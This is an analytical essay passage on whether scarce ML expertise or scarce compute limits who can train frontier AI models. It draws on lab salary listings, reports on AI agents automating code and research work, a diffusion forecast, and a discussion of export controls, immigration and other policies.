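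Ordinary engineering discipline prevents part of this. Recording the exact code and data behind every experiment would have removed several of Brockman's early frustrations, and an engineer from any good software company would know how to set that up. ML practitioners add their own checks, such as training on a handful of examples to confirm that the model can memorise them, or reproducing a published result before trying anything new. These habits take days to learn, but learning to tell whether a training run is going well takes much longer. This is especially true in reinforcement learning, where OpenAI warns applicants that one failure can involve the model's behaviour, the training data, the evaluation software and the machines at once.

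### What advertised salaries show

The two laboratories' advertised salaries don't show higher pay for jobs that ask for ML expertise. Such jobs should pay more if that expertise were much scarcer and more valuable than general software skill. Anthropic's *Machine Learning Systems Engineer, RL Engineering*, an earlier version of the RL Engineering advertisement, can be compared directly with a research post from the same month.

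| Job and date of the advertisement | ML experience | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, pretraining research, January 2026 | Asked for | $340,000–425,000 |
| Anthropic, reinforcement learning research, January 2026 | Asked for | $280,000–425,000 |
| Anthropic, RL Engineering, January 2026 | Optional | $500,000–1,120,000 |
| Anthropic, inference, August 2026 | Optional | $300,000–485,000 |
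| OpenAI, training research, late 2026 | Asked for | $300,000–600,000 |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning infrastructure, June 2026 | Some ML infrastructure | $295,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI, Platform Systems, September 2026 | Not mentioned | $380,000–500,000 |

The laboratories clearly pay engineers a great deal whether or not they have worked in ML. In January, the lowest salary for Anthropic's RL engineers was higher than the highest for its pretraining researchers. At OpenAI, the midpoint of the salary range was $450,000 for the training researcher and $440,000 for the Platform Systems engineer, a job that doesn't require any knowledge of ML. These figures leave out shares, which can be worth more than the salary and may differ between the jobs. Some of the posts may also be more senior than others. OpenAI's research advertisement still describes GPT-4o as a recent model, so its salary range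 may be out of date.

The ranges also changed too much during 2026 to show small differences. By August, Anthropic had lowered the top of the RL Engineering range from $1.12 million to $850,000. The top for Pretraining Scaling in San Francisco rose from $560,000 to $850,000, according to Anthropic's May listing, *Research Engineer*. The Code RL post has the same upper limit, so Anthropic may have adopted common pay bands for jobs it considered equally senior. In that case, the salaries reflect the company's grading system more than the market for each skill.

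### What very large offers show

A few well-known researchers, such as those Meta recruited from its rivals in 2025, are in a different market. Companies don't publish individual offers, but as an invented example, a package worth $100 million over four years comes to $25 million a year, or 50 times the top salary for OpenAI's Platform Systems engineers. The same $25 million would pay 66 engineers on $500,000 salaries for nine months, at $375,000 each, while they retrained as Brockman did. If half of them succeeded, the company would gain 33 ML practitioners for one year of the researcher's pay.

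A company that chooses the researcher must believe that the 33 couldn't do what that person can. This is the best argument from pay that ML expertise matters, and it fits the evidence that a few months of study don't produce research judgement. But it doesn't follow that such expertise decides who reaches the frontier.

Large computing budgets partly explain the large pay offers. Given Anthropic's R&D compute budget for 2025, a researcher who made its use of chips 0.6% more efficient would have been worth $25 million that year. At a company that spends a hundredth as much, the same researcher would be worth $250,000 a year. Large offers therefore became rational as budgets grew, even if expertise mattered no more than before.

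Scarcity also raises pay without making a skill more useful. Suppose two laboratories want the same researcher, who would be worth $30 million a year to one and $25 million to the other. The first will have to pay about $25 million. If fifty equally good people were available, either could hire one for much less, though that person would be worth just as much to it. An employer therefore thinks someone is worth at least roughly what it pays them, and a software engineer on $500,000 may be worth many times that. People who have led a large training run are bound to be scarce, because few companies carry out such runs and each needs few leaders. OpenAI named only eighteen core contributors to the pretraining of GPT-4.

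A company may also hire a famous researcher to impress investors. Sutskever's reputation probably helped his company raise its money. If a well-known name helps a start-up raise an extra $500 million, a very large pay package is worthwhile even if the person never improves a model. This explanation fits young companies better than Meta, which could pay for its recruits and chips out of advertising profits, though Meta may have hoped that famous names would attract other researchers. It can't explain the advertised salaries, because hiring an unknown engineer doesn't impress investors. If companies are paying for reputation, they should also announce the people they pay most, whereas a company buying a useful secret might prefer to keep quiet.

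Finally, the employer may be paying for what the researcher knows about a rival. Trade-secret law forbids people to take documents or code to a new job, but they still remember which ideas worked. Knowing which ones failed may be almost as useful, because companies seldom publish failures and another company would otherwise have to pay to repeat them. A method that cuts compute by a factor of three would save about $67 million on a $100 million training run. A recruit who brought such a method would repay a $25 million salary in the first year, even without contributing any new ideas.

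Knowledge of a laboratory's private methods loses its value quickly, because the rest of the field would probably catch up within about a year. After that, the employer is paying for the researcher's next idea. If companies mainly want private knowledge, they should offer much more to someone who left a leading laboratory last month than to an equally accomplished person who left two years ago, and should pay most of it at the start. If they want judgement, the two offers should be similar. Meta recruited people who were still working for its competitors, which fits either motive, because those people had both recent private knowledge and good records. Only the companies have the pay figures that would show which motive matters more.

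One person can also take only part of a laboratory's knowledge to a new employer. Anthropic tells applicants for Pretraining Scaling that they will build up institutional knowledge that "can't be easily transferred". Much of it concerns the company's own code, its machines and the ways its runs tend to fail, and some is spread among colleagues who each know one part. A researcher who moves alone brings ideas about what to train, but the new employer's software may not yet support them. A well-funded new laboratory would probably gain more by hiring several people who had worked together, including the engineers who ran the cluster, than by spending the same money on one famous researcher.

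## What changes when AI systems write the code and run the experiments

Laboratories now give much of their technical work to AI agents, language models that can edit files, run programs, read the results and continue until a task is done. If agents make either software skill or ML expertise easy to obtain, the need for that skill will no longer be much of a barrier to newcomers, whatever laboratories have paid for it. The evidence that agents can do the work is much stronger for software than for research judgement. Most of it comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents they are measuring.

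### Writing and repairing code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. That figure measures lines of code rather than the share of engineers' work, and people still decided what to build and reviewed the result. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without any AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

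Some of this work is the systems engineering that large training runs depend on. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two or three days. Anthropic chose this example, but the fault was realistic.

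Anthropic also gives each new model the same speed test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic runs the test and reports the results itself.

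The 52-fold gain depends on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training. Meta trained Llama 3 at a utilisation of about 0.4, so even perfect code doing the same arithmetic on the same chips could have been only 1/0.4 = 2.5 times faster. The comparison between models, and with a person on the same task, is more informative because it shows that agents have become extremely good at a job with a fixed goal and a result that a program can measure. This ability would help a newcomer with slow training code much more than it would help Meta.

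OpenAI's researchers also seem to prefer an agent to another engineer. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the company's newest model than a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. The choice was hypothetical and the respondents work for OpenAI, which makes the model, but the margin is large.

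### How much research the laboratories hand over

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

The agents often failed or needed help. According to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), in October they completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

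The success rate also varied widely by type of work. The figures below for technical questions and for environments (the tasks and scoring programs developers use to train and test models) come from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Share that agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
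| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

These results don't divide by whether a task needs software skill or ML expertise. OpenAI's agents did worst at inference, the work for which Anthropic asks applicants for the least ML experience. They did best at monitoring training runs, although learning to tell when a run is going wrong can take years of practice. But most checks on a run probably find nothing wrong, so a high success rate there doesn't show how often an agent would notice a rare fault like SmolLM3's identical random seeds.

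Agents are also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000, more than the top advertised salary for the company's Platform Systems engineers. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, but a newcomer would. Agents let an organisation spend money instead of hiring, which helps if it has plenty of money but few staff.

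Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an Anthropic index that rates the company's AI research and development from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement), using internal records such as Slack messages. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the work (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. At this level, Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the work reached level 5, at which an AI system would also identify the problem and decide what to do about it. A task can therefore count as led by Claude even if a person decided it was worth doing.

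OpenAI looked at this more directly by sorting agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Agents did more in these phases between January and August, but high-level planning remained rare, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. As Infobae reports, pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they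 named for both models.

### Research with a score to improve

Agents have done their best research on problems where a program can score each attempt. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety: how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The result is a share of a gap:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well the weak model does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when developers train it on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, recovering half the gap would mean scoring 70%. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

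The agents came up with the hypotheses and designed the experiments, so the work involved some research judgement. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents also had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, and they could check every idea against the score. Their method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is a problem human researchers also have with small experiments.

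*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys other work of this kind. Agents have beaten a human baseline in the GPT-2 speed contest by searching through many training configurations. PostTrainBench, a 2026 benchmark, has agents post-train small language models within a time limit and scores the results automatically on question-answering tests. Its public results include a note that GPT-5.5 kept stopping early and someone had to tell it to continue each time.

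Post-training a small model for a known test leaves out much of a frontier laboratory's work, because the laboratory must decide what to reward before anyone can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues cite a more open-ended post-training experiment by the AI Village project, in which poor choice of data was one of the agents' main failings. They also mention OpenAI's claim in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. The 81-page system card, which covers the models' abilities and risks, has no mention of this contribution, so it is hard to tell how much of the judgement was the model's.

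### An independent test on unpublished research

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know what agents would do without a score to improve. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading ML conference, but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Those researchers had spent months on the same questions and could judge the agents' results.

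One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. The authors gave no hints about promising approaches. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and full access to a computer and the web. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers.

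The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset finished papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the agent found and fixed the fault. The project's staff patched a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

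The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1. David Africa, an author of the personas study, called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand" and thought the agent had chosen its methods after seeing the results. He also said that the traits it tested seemed hand-picked, that the training data was small for no stated reason, and that one of the measures might have been circular. Viet Nguyen, who judged the tables paper, objected that the agent had concluded that no signal from inside the model could work after a few had failed. He also found little in the paper that earlier work hadn't already done.

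Both authors thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too soon. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time defending the claim that the task couldn't be done. A human researcher might have gone back and tested one of the six properly.

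More resources would probably not have helped, since both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Criticism didn't help much either. An AI reviewer using the conference's review form raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and it never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviewer had listed the fatal problems among many small ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important.

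To check whether the result depended on one model, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a more realistic dataset, but its experiments were again too small, and it again contributed nothing new. It made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little to test its best candidate.

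Two questions are a small sample. The judges knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approaches. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves out of control, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have contributed to one agent's negative claim. Both companies have since released stronger models. Even so, the objections were mostly about reasoning and choice of data, which an expert can assess regardless of who wrote the paper. The agents' own reviewer agreed with many of the objections.

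Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that frontier development may not need much research of this kind. Pretraining does have a score, the loss, which a team can measure after every experiment. Agents can probably search for better settings in small models as they did in the speed contest. But someone still has to decide which results from small models to trust at full size, and that is closer to the work these agents failed at.

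### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, software skill becomes abundant and research judgement becomes the scarce input. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation, shows why. If agents speed up a share p of the work by a factor s and leave the rest alone, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose coding and running experiments take 80% of a project's time and agents do them ten times faster. The whole project then goes 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times faster. The remaining work, such as choosing experiments and judging results, took 20% of the original project's time but takes 71% of the shorter project's. Even infinitely fast agents could not make the project more than five times faster. Something similar has already happened at Anthropic, where people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

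The limited supply of chips strengthens this reading, because it restricts how many large tests a laboratory can run, and writing the code faster doesn't make a poor idea more likely to pass one. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute, which suggests that they would rather lose a given share of their colleagues than the same share of their compute.

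On the other reading, agents will supply the judgement too, and neither skill will remain much of a barrier. Anthropic argues that brilliant new ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, fixing what breaks and trying again, which agents can largely do. It also suggests that AI systems may acquire research taste, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked.

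Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, made the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

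People had made poor choices at all of these moments, so beating them was easier than it sounds. At 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If every moment in a project belonged to one of these two kinds, a model would win more than half overall only if people chose badly at more than 68% of them:

0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 = 0.50

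Good researchers presumably do better than that. The improvement between models is more impressive than the level they had reached.

The first reading fits the evidence from 2026 better. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were good at fixing what broke but bad at deciding when to abandon an approach, which weakens Anthropic's argument that repeated fixing is most of research. But people's remaining advantage could be brief. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas in one model, then gave Codex some of the credit for ideas in another released less than three months later. One OpenAI researcher reported still being better at telling which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last. These are the impressions of a few people, who can't easily separate an agent's contribution from their own.

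AI agents can also speed up research before they have good judgement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises Anthropic's risk assessment for overlooking the chance that AI speeds up research substantially before automating it fully. An experienced team with agents can already try more ideas than before, and so apply its judgement to more work. Agents could therefore widen that team's lead over one that has the same software but doesn't know what to try.

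Under the second reading, newcomers would benefit only if they could use agents as capable as those inside the leading laboratories, and they may not be able to. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't properly test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

### Whether agents make up for a lack of ML experience

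None of these measurements shows whether a good software engineer with no ML background could train a good model with an agent's help. The people who used agents at Anthropic and OpenAI worked alongside experienced researchers, and most of those polled were researchers themselves. In Kirgis and colleagues' test, nobody directed the research. Anthropic separately studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent to see whether people without formal coding experience can direct one through complex technical work. That study concerns a lack of software skill, whereas the engineer training a model would lack ML knowledge.

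An agent can help a beginner apply published knowledge. It can find a suitable learning rate, explain how to adjust it for a larger model and write the code to do so. It might also notice the kind of hidden bug that spoiled Greg Brockman's first project at OpenAI. Anthropic estimates that automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before they reached users.

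Beginners would have more trouble knowing when the agent was wrong. Africa and Nguyen could see that the agents' experiments didn't support their conclusions because they had worked on the same questions for months. An engineer new to the field would have received a well-typeset paper, working code and a long list of caveats, with little idea which caveats invalidated the conclusions. On a large training run, the same engineer might accept an agent's claim that a method doesn't work when the agent's test was too small to show that, or pay for a full run based on a result that holds only for small models.

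A direct test would give several teams of strong software engineers and several teams of ML researchers the same chips and agents, have each team train a model, and compare the results. Using small models could make the test affordable, but the teams would then also have to predict which of their methods would work at a larger size. If the engineers did as well as the researchers at both training and prediction, agents would have removed most of the advantage of ML experience. If they matched the researchers only at training small models, they would still lack the judgement needed when a team can afford only one full-sized run.

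## What the answer implies for who can build frontier systems

An organisation needs four things at once to train a frontier system: money for computing power, a supplier that can deliver the chips, people who can do the work, and knowledge of the methods and failures that laboratories don't publish. DeepSeek's founder said that his company had never been short of money but couldn't buy advanced chips. Meta had money, chips and excellent engineers, but Llama 4 still disappointed.

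An invented example shows how the conditions interact. Suppose 1,000 organisations would like to build a frontier system.

| What they lack | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 |
| Only money | 30 |
| Only access to chips | 8 |
| Only people | 5 |
| Only private knowledge | 3 |
| Two or more of these | 942 |

If skilled people became easy to find, the number of possible developers would rise from 12 to 17. Hundreds of other organisations would also get the staff they wanted, but they would still lack money, chips or private knowledge. Removing a barrier adds only the organisations that faced no other. The increase is small here because the estimate assumes that an organisation rich enough for a frontier run can usually hire a team as well.

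Any of the 12 would have to stop if it lost one of the four things, so a government can keep an organisation out by denying it just one of them. To bring an organisation in, a government has to supply everything it lacks.

### A forecast from 2022

Cottier's forecast for GPT-3-like models offers a rough test of which barrier matters. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which summarizes his research, defines these as dense models trained to predict text with at least 10²³ FLOP. About ten developers had built one by August 2022. DeepMind's scaling result had just cut the cost of matching GPT-3 by two-thirds, to about $960,000 for a team that rented its chips. Cottier estimated that ten times as many developers could afford this, so about 100 more would build such a model by August 2024 if talent were no barrier. Allowing for talent, he expected about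 20.

Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), which counts models rather than developers, lists 32 trained with more than 10²³ FLOP by 2022 and 127 by October 2024. Another 94 probably passed the threshold, but their developers had published too little to confirm it.

Epoch AI's table of *Compute-intensive models* gives a minimum for the number of developers. By the end of August 2024, twelve developers missing from Cottier's list had each announced a model above about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP: Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, ByteDance, Inflection, Mistral, Reka, Saudi Aramco, SenseTime, xAI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Some of the compute figures are guesses that could be off by a factor of 30, but even then these models would pass 10²³ FLOP. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) adds DeepSeek, Baichuan and Huawei to the developers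 with models above the threshold.

That makes at least 15 new developers. A full count of the smaller models would add others, but the total probably wouldn't reach 100. At most 189 of Epoch AI's known and probable models were new since 2022, so to reach 100, more than half would each have to come from a different newcomer. But large companies release many models, and Meta alone had released a dozen downloadable ones of this size by April 2024. So the forecast of 20 was much closer, though some newcomers don't say whether their models are dense, as Cottier's definition requires.

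It is tempting to conclude that a shortage of talent kept the other 80 out. But the forecast of 100 also depended on a guess about money. Cottier assumed that capital follows a power law, in which the number of organisations with more than x dollars is proportional to

x^(−a)

When the cost falls by a factor of three, the number of organizations that can afford it rises by a factor of 3^a. For that number to rise tenfold, a must be about 2.1. If a were 1, the number would only triple, and the forecast would have been about 30 even with no shortage of talent.

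Demand changed too, because a company that wanted a model like GPT-3 could download one and had little reason to spend a million dollars building its own. Of the 81 confirmed models that Rahman and colleagues found in April 2024, 38 had downloadable weights. The twelve newcomers were aiming higher, and each used at least 30 times as much compute as the definition requires. Most were large companies or well-funded start-ups, not small groups that had been waiting for the price to fall.

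Of the 81 models, companies built 71 by themselves and universities only 2, although universities employ many people who know ML and some could have found a million dollars for an important project. Their low count suggests that published knowledge isn't enough, but they may have lacked systems engineers, chips or any wish to copy a model several years old. The forecast's outcome is consistent with a shortage of talent but doesn't show that there was one.

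### How many developers are near the frontier

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4. They came from 12 developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them, and the rest came from ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, Saudi Aramco, xAI and Zhipu. Epoch AI found 22 other models that might have passed the threshold.

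Compute is an imperfect guide to who is near the frontier. Saudi Aramco, an oil company, is on the list for a model it hadn't released. DeepSeek is missing, and even its 2026 model, V4, used slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The threshold also becomes a less useful guide each year. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, about 22 times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4.

If chips ran at the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3 and cost $2 per hour each, training Grok 3 would have cost about $640 million. Buying the chips costs more: at $30,000 per H100, the 100,000 in xAI's first large cluster would have cost $3 billion, not counting the building or the network. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would need up to 70 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment would add to that.

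Spending on the largest training runs grows 2.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. At that rate, a developer that could just afford a leading run at $100 million would need about $1.4 billion for one three years later. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that compute serves users rather than training models, but a newcomer would still need customers or very patient investors to keep up.

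Developers of open-weight models have nevertheless stayed fairly close to the frontier. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The previous estimate was three months and 7 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025, but two measurements are too few to show a trend. The gap also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

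The four-month lag measures the best open-weight model at each date, and a few companies make nearly all the contenders, so it doesn't mean that any organisation can build a model only four months behind. One of these companies, Moonshot, released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. It scored 148 on the index, while OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150 the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as much. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and Moonshot could draw on nearly six more months of published methods, and perhaps on distillation. Even so, a skilled team can apparently come close to a recent frontier model without matching its compute.

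### Who can build under each combination

Expertise and compute can each be scarce or plentiful, and who can build a frontier system depends on both.

If experienced researchers and chips are both scarce, only organisations that can buy or have built up both can compete. A good university group would lack the chips, and a rich company without an experienced team would risk wasting the chips it bought. The frontier in 2026 fits this description reasonably well. xAI and Meta spent heavily on experienced researchers and on chips.

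If expertise is scarce but compute is plentiful, then who can build frontier systems depends on who has the experts. A dozen researchers and engineers who leave a leading laboratory together can start a serious competitor, because they can rent the compute they need. Companies that own data centres have to bid for such teams, which raises pay. Countries with strong laboratories gain more developers than countries that have only money.

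If expertise is plentiful but compute is scarce, whoever controls the chips can build a frontier system. Cloud companies, very rich technology firms and governments with large energy supplies would have an advantage, because any of them could find a competent team. Capable AI agents would make expertise more plentiful if outsiders could use them in place of experienced staff. The leading laboratories could then lose their advantage in staff but still face few new competitors, because most newcomers could not pay for a cluster.

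If the necessary skills and budget were both plentiful, hundreds of organisations could build a frontier system, and the number that did would depend on how many expected to gain from it. Building a model like GPT-3 is probably close to this point. A start-up can rent the chips and find the method in published papers, but it can also download a better model for free, so it may gain little from building its own. The skills and budget needed for a model at that level were exceptional in 2020 and are now common, but those needed at today's frontier are not.

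### Training across many sites

Decentralised training might allow a group to reach a larger scale without a single large cluster. Ordinary data parallelism needs a fast network because the copies of the model exchange gradients after every step. For the largest Llama 3 model, these gradients take up 810 gigabytes as 16-bit numbers. Sending them between two sites over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 11 minutes. Meta's cluster took about six seconds per step, so chips at separate sites would sit idle more than 99% of the time.

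Each site can instead train its own full copy of the model for, say, 500 steps before the sites average their parameter changes. At six seconds a step, they would train for 50 minutes and wait for 11, so they would be training about 82% of the time. Compressing the changes would shorten the wait further.

Training copies of a model at separate sites and averaging them periodically makes the engineering easier but the ML harder. Copies trained on different text drift apart between exchanges, and their average may be worse than a model trained in the ordinary way. Someone has to decide how long the copies can safely train alone, and an interval that works in small experiments may be wrong for a large model. The sites also need software that keeps working when one of them drops out.

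The method also doesn't reduce the total compute needed. Ten universities with 1,000 H100 chips each could in principle repeat Llama 3's pretraining in about four and a half months, if they matched Meta's speed per chip and lost only 18% of the time to waiting. The 10,000 chips would be expensive, and the resulting model would be near the standard of 2024. Each site would also need enough chips to hold a complete copy of the model, which took 128 in Meta's arrangement, so volunteers with one chip at home couldn't join in this way.

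Decentralised training helps organisations that have chips in several places but no single site with enough space or power. That includes the leading laboratories, since OpenAI already had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters. Decentralised training could also make large training runs harder for governments to detect, because no single building would contain an unusual number of chips.

### What each policy assumes

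Governments and laboratories can change who is able to build frontier systems, but each measure depends on an assumption about what is scarce.

| Policy | Expertise | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Plentiful in the target country | Scarce there |
| Easier immigration for skilled workers | Scarce in the host country | Plentiful there |
| Limits on publication | Scarce among rivals | Plentiful among rivals |
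| Security against theft of a trained model | Scarce for the thief | Scarce for the thief |
| Security against theft of methods and code | Scarce for the thief | Plentiful for the thief |
| Public compute | Plentiful outside companies | Scarce there |
| Refusing to enforce non-compete agreements | Scarce, and held by established companies | Plentiful for start-ups |

Export controls make the most sense against a country with capable laboratories, such as China, because a country without such laboratories couldn't make good use of the chips. The trouble DeepSeek had buying chips suggests that the controls had an effect, though the company still came close to the frontier. Denying chips can slow a skilled team, but it also gives the team a strong reason to use each chip efficiently.

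Immigration rules affect how many skilled researchers a country's laboratories can recruit. Each recruit adds a good deal if the laboratories have chips sitting idle for lack of skilled staff, but less if experiments are already queuing for chips. Attracting foreign researchers may also weaken a rival. But by Zegart and Johnston's count, many of the researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China, and a more open American visa system would not necessarily have drawn them away.

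Limits on publication can delay rivals by months. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper for four months, and that DeepMind held back its paper on Gopher, its first model better than GPT-3, for nine months. It also estimates that, without the published work on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another developer would have made the same discoveries about six months later (range: 1 to 18 months). The summary recommends that laboratories privately discuss the risks of disclosing important methods, and that they control access to large new datasets instead of letting anyone download them. Such limits would also hurt small domestic developers that rely on published methods, as Arcee did.

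Trained models and the methods used to build them need protection from different people. Someone who steals a trained model can skip the training and needs only enough chips to run it. Rethink Priorities puts the computing cost of the largest practical deployment of a GPT-3-like model at about 20% of the cost of developing it, with a range of 10% to 68%. Stolen methods and code are useful mainly to a company that already has a large cluster. They could save the company months of experiments, although its staff would still need to adapt them to its own machines.

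Public compute has worked for models behind the frontier, such as BLOOM. But the French grant for BLOOM would cover only 45 minutes of Anthropic's current spending on compute and infrastructure. A public scheme could let universities study large models or train modest ones, but it would need many billions of dollars to create another frontier developer.

Rules on non-compete agreements affect how easily experienced people can take their knowledge to a new employer. California doesn't enforce these agreements, which helps start-ups, provided investors will pay for their chips. If compute is the main barrier to building frontier systems, researchers will mostly use this freedom to move between companies that are already rich.

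### Whether compute or talent is the tighter limit

Cottier concluded that compute was the largest obstacle to building GPT-3-like models, followed by ML and engineering expertise, and he expected compute to remain the largest for future systems. In its summary, Rethink Priorities estimates that computing cost the average project 16 times as much as its staff, with a range of 3 to 81. It also favours regulating compute, partly because compute is easier to control than data or ideas. A government can, for example, count chips and stop shipments of them.

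The best reply is that a small wage bill doesn't prove that people are easy to find. The estimate covers salaries but leaves out the cost of finding a team that can train a large model and the time its members took to learn. Such a team can be essential even if its wages are a small part of total spending. Meta had ample compute and still had trouble with Llama 4, which shows that compute alone isn't enough.

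Those who think talent is the tighter limit can point to Meta's 2025 pay offers and to the CSET survey, in which more respondents would have spent extra money on people than on compute. The slow response to GPT-3 also supports their view. Rethink Priorities judges that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a similar model, but were held back because they hadn't realised how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with scale. Recognising that before someone else proves it takes research judgement.

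But GPT-3's publication made that insight available to everyone, and both companies went on to train better models. Organisations without millions of dollars could read the same paper but still had to wait for a sponsor, as EleutherAI did, because skill alone couldn't get them a cluster. Companies can also acquire expertise faster than manufacturers can make chips. A company with enough money can recruit an experienced team within months, and Arcee's staff gained much of their experience while building their models.

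The argument for compute is therefore stronger for explaining how many organisations can attempt a frontier model than for comparing those that already have the chips. Companies often recruit from each other, so hiring may change which one leads without increasing the number that can build frontier models. More chips could allow new companies to enter, but only if enough people know how to use them, and nobody has counted how many complete teams the existing workforce could supply.
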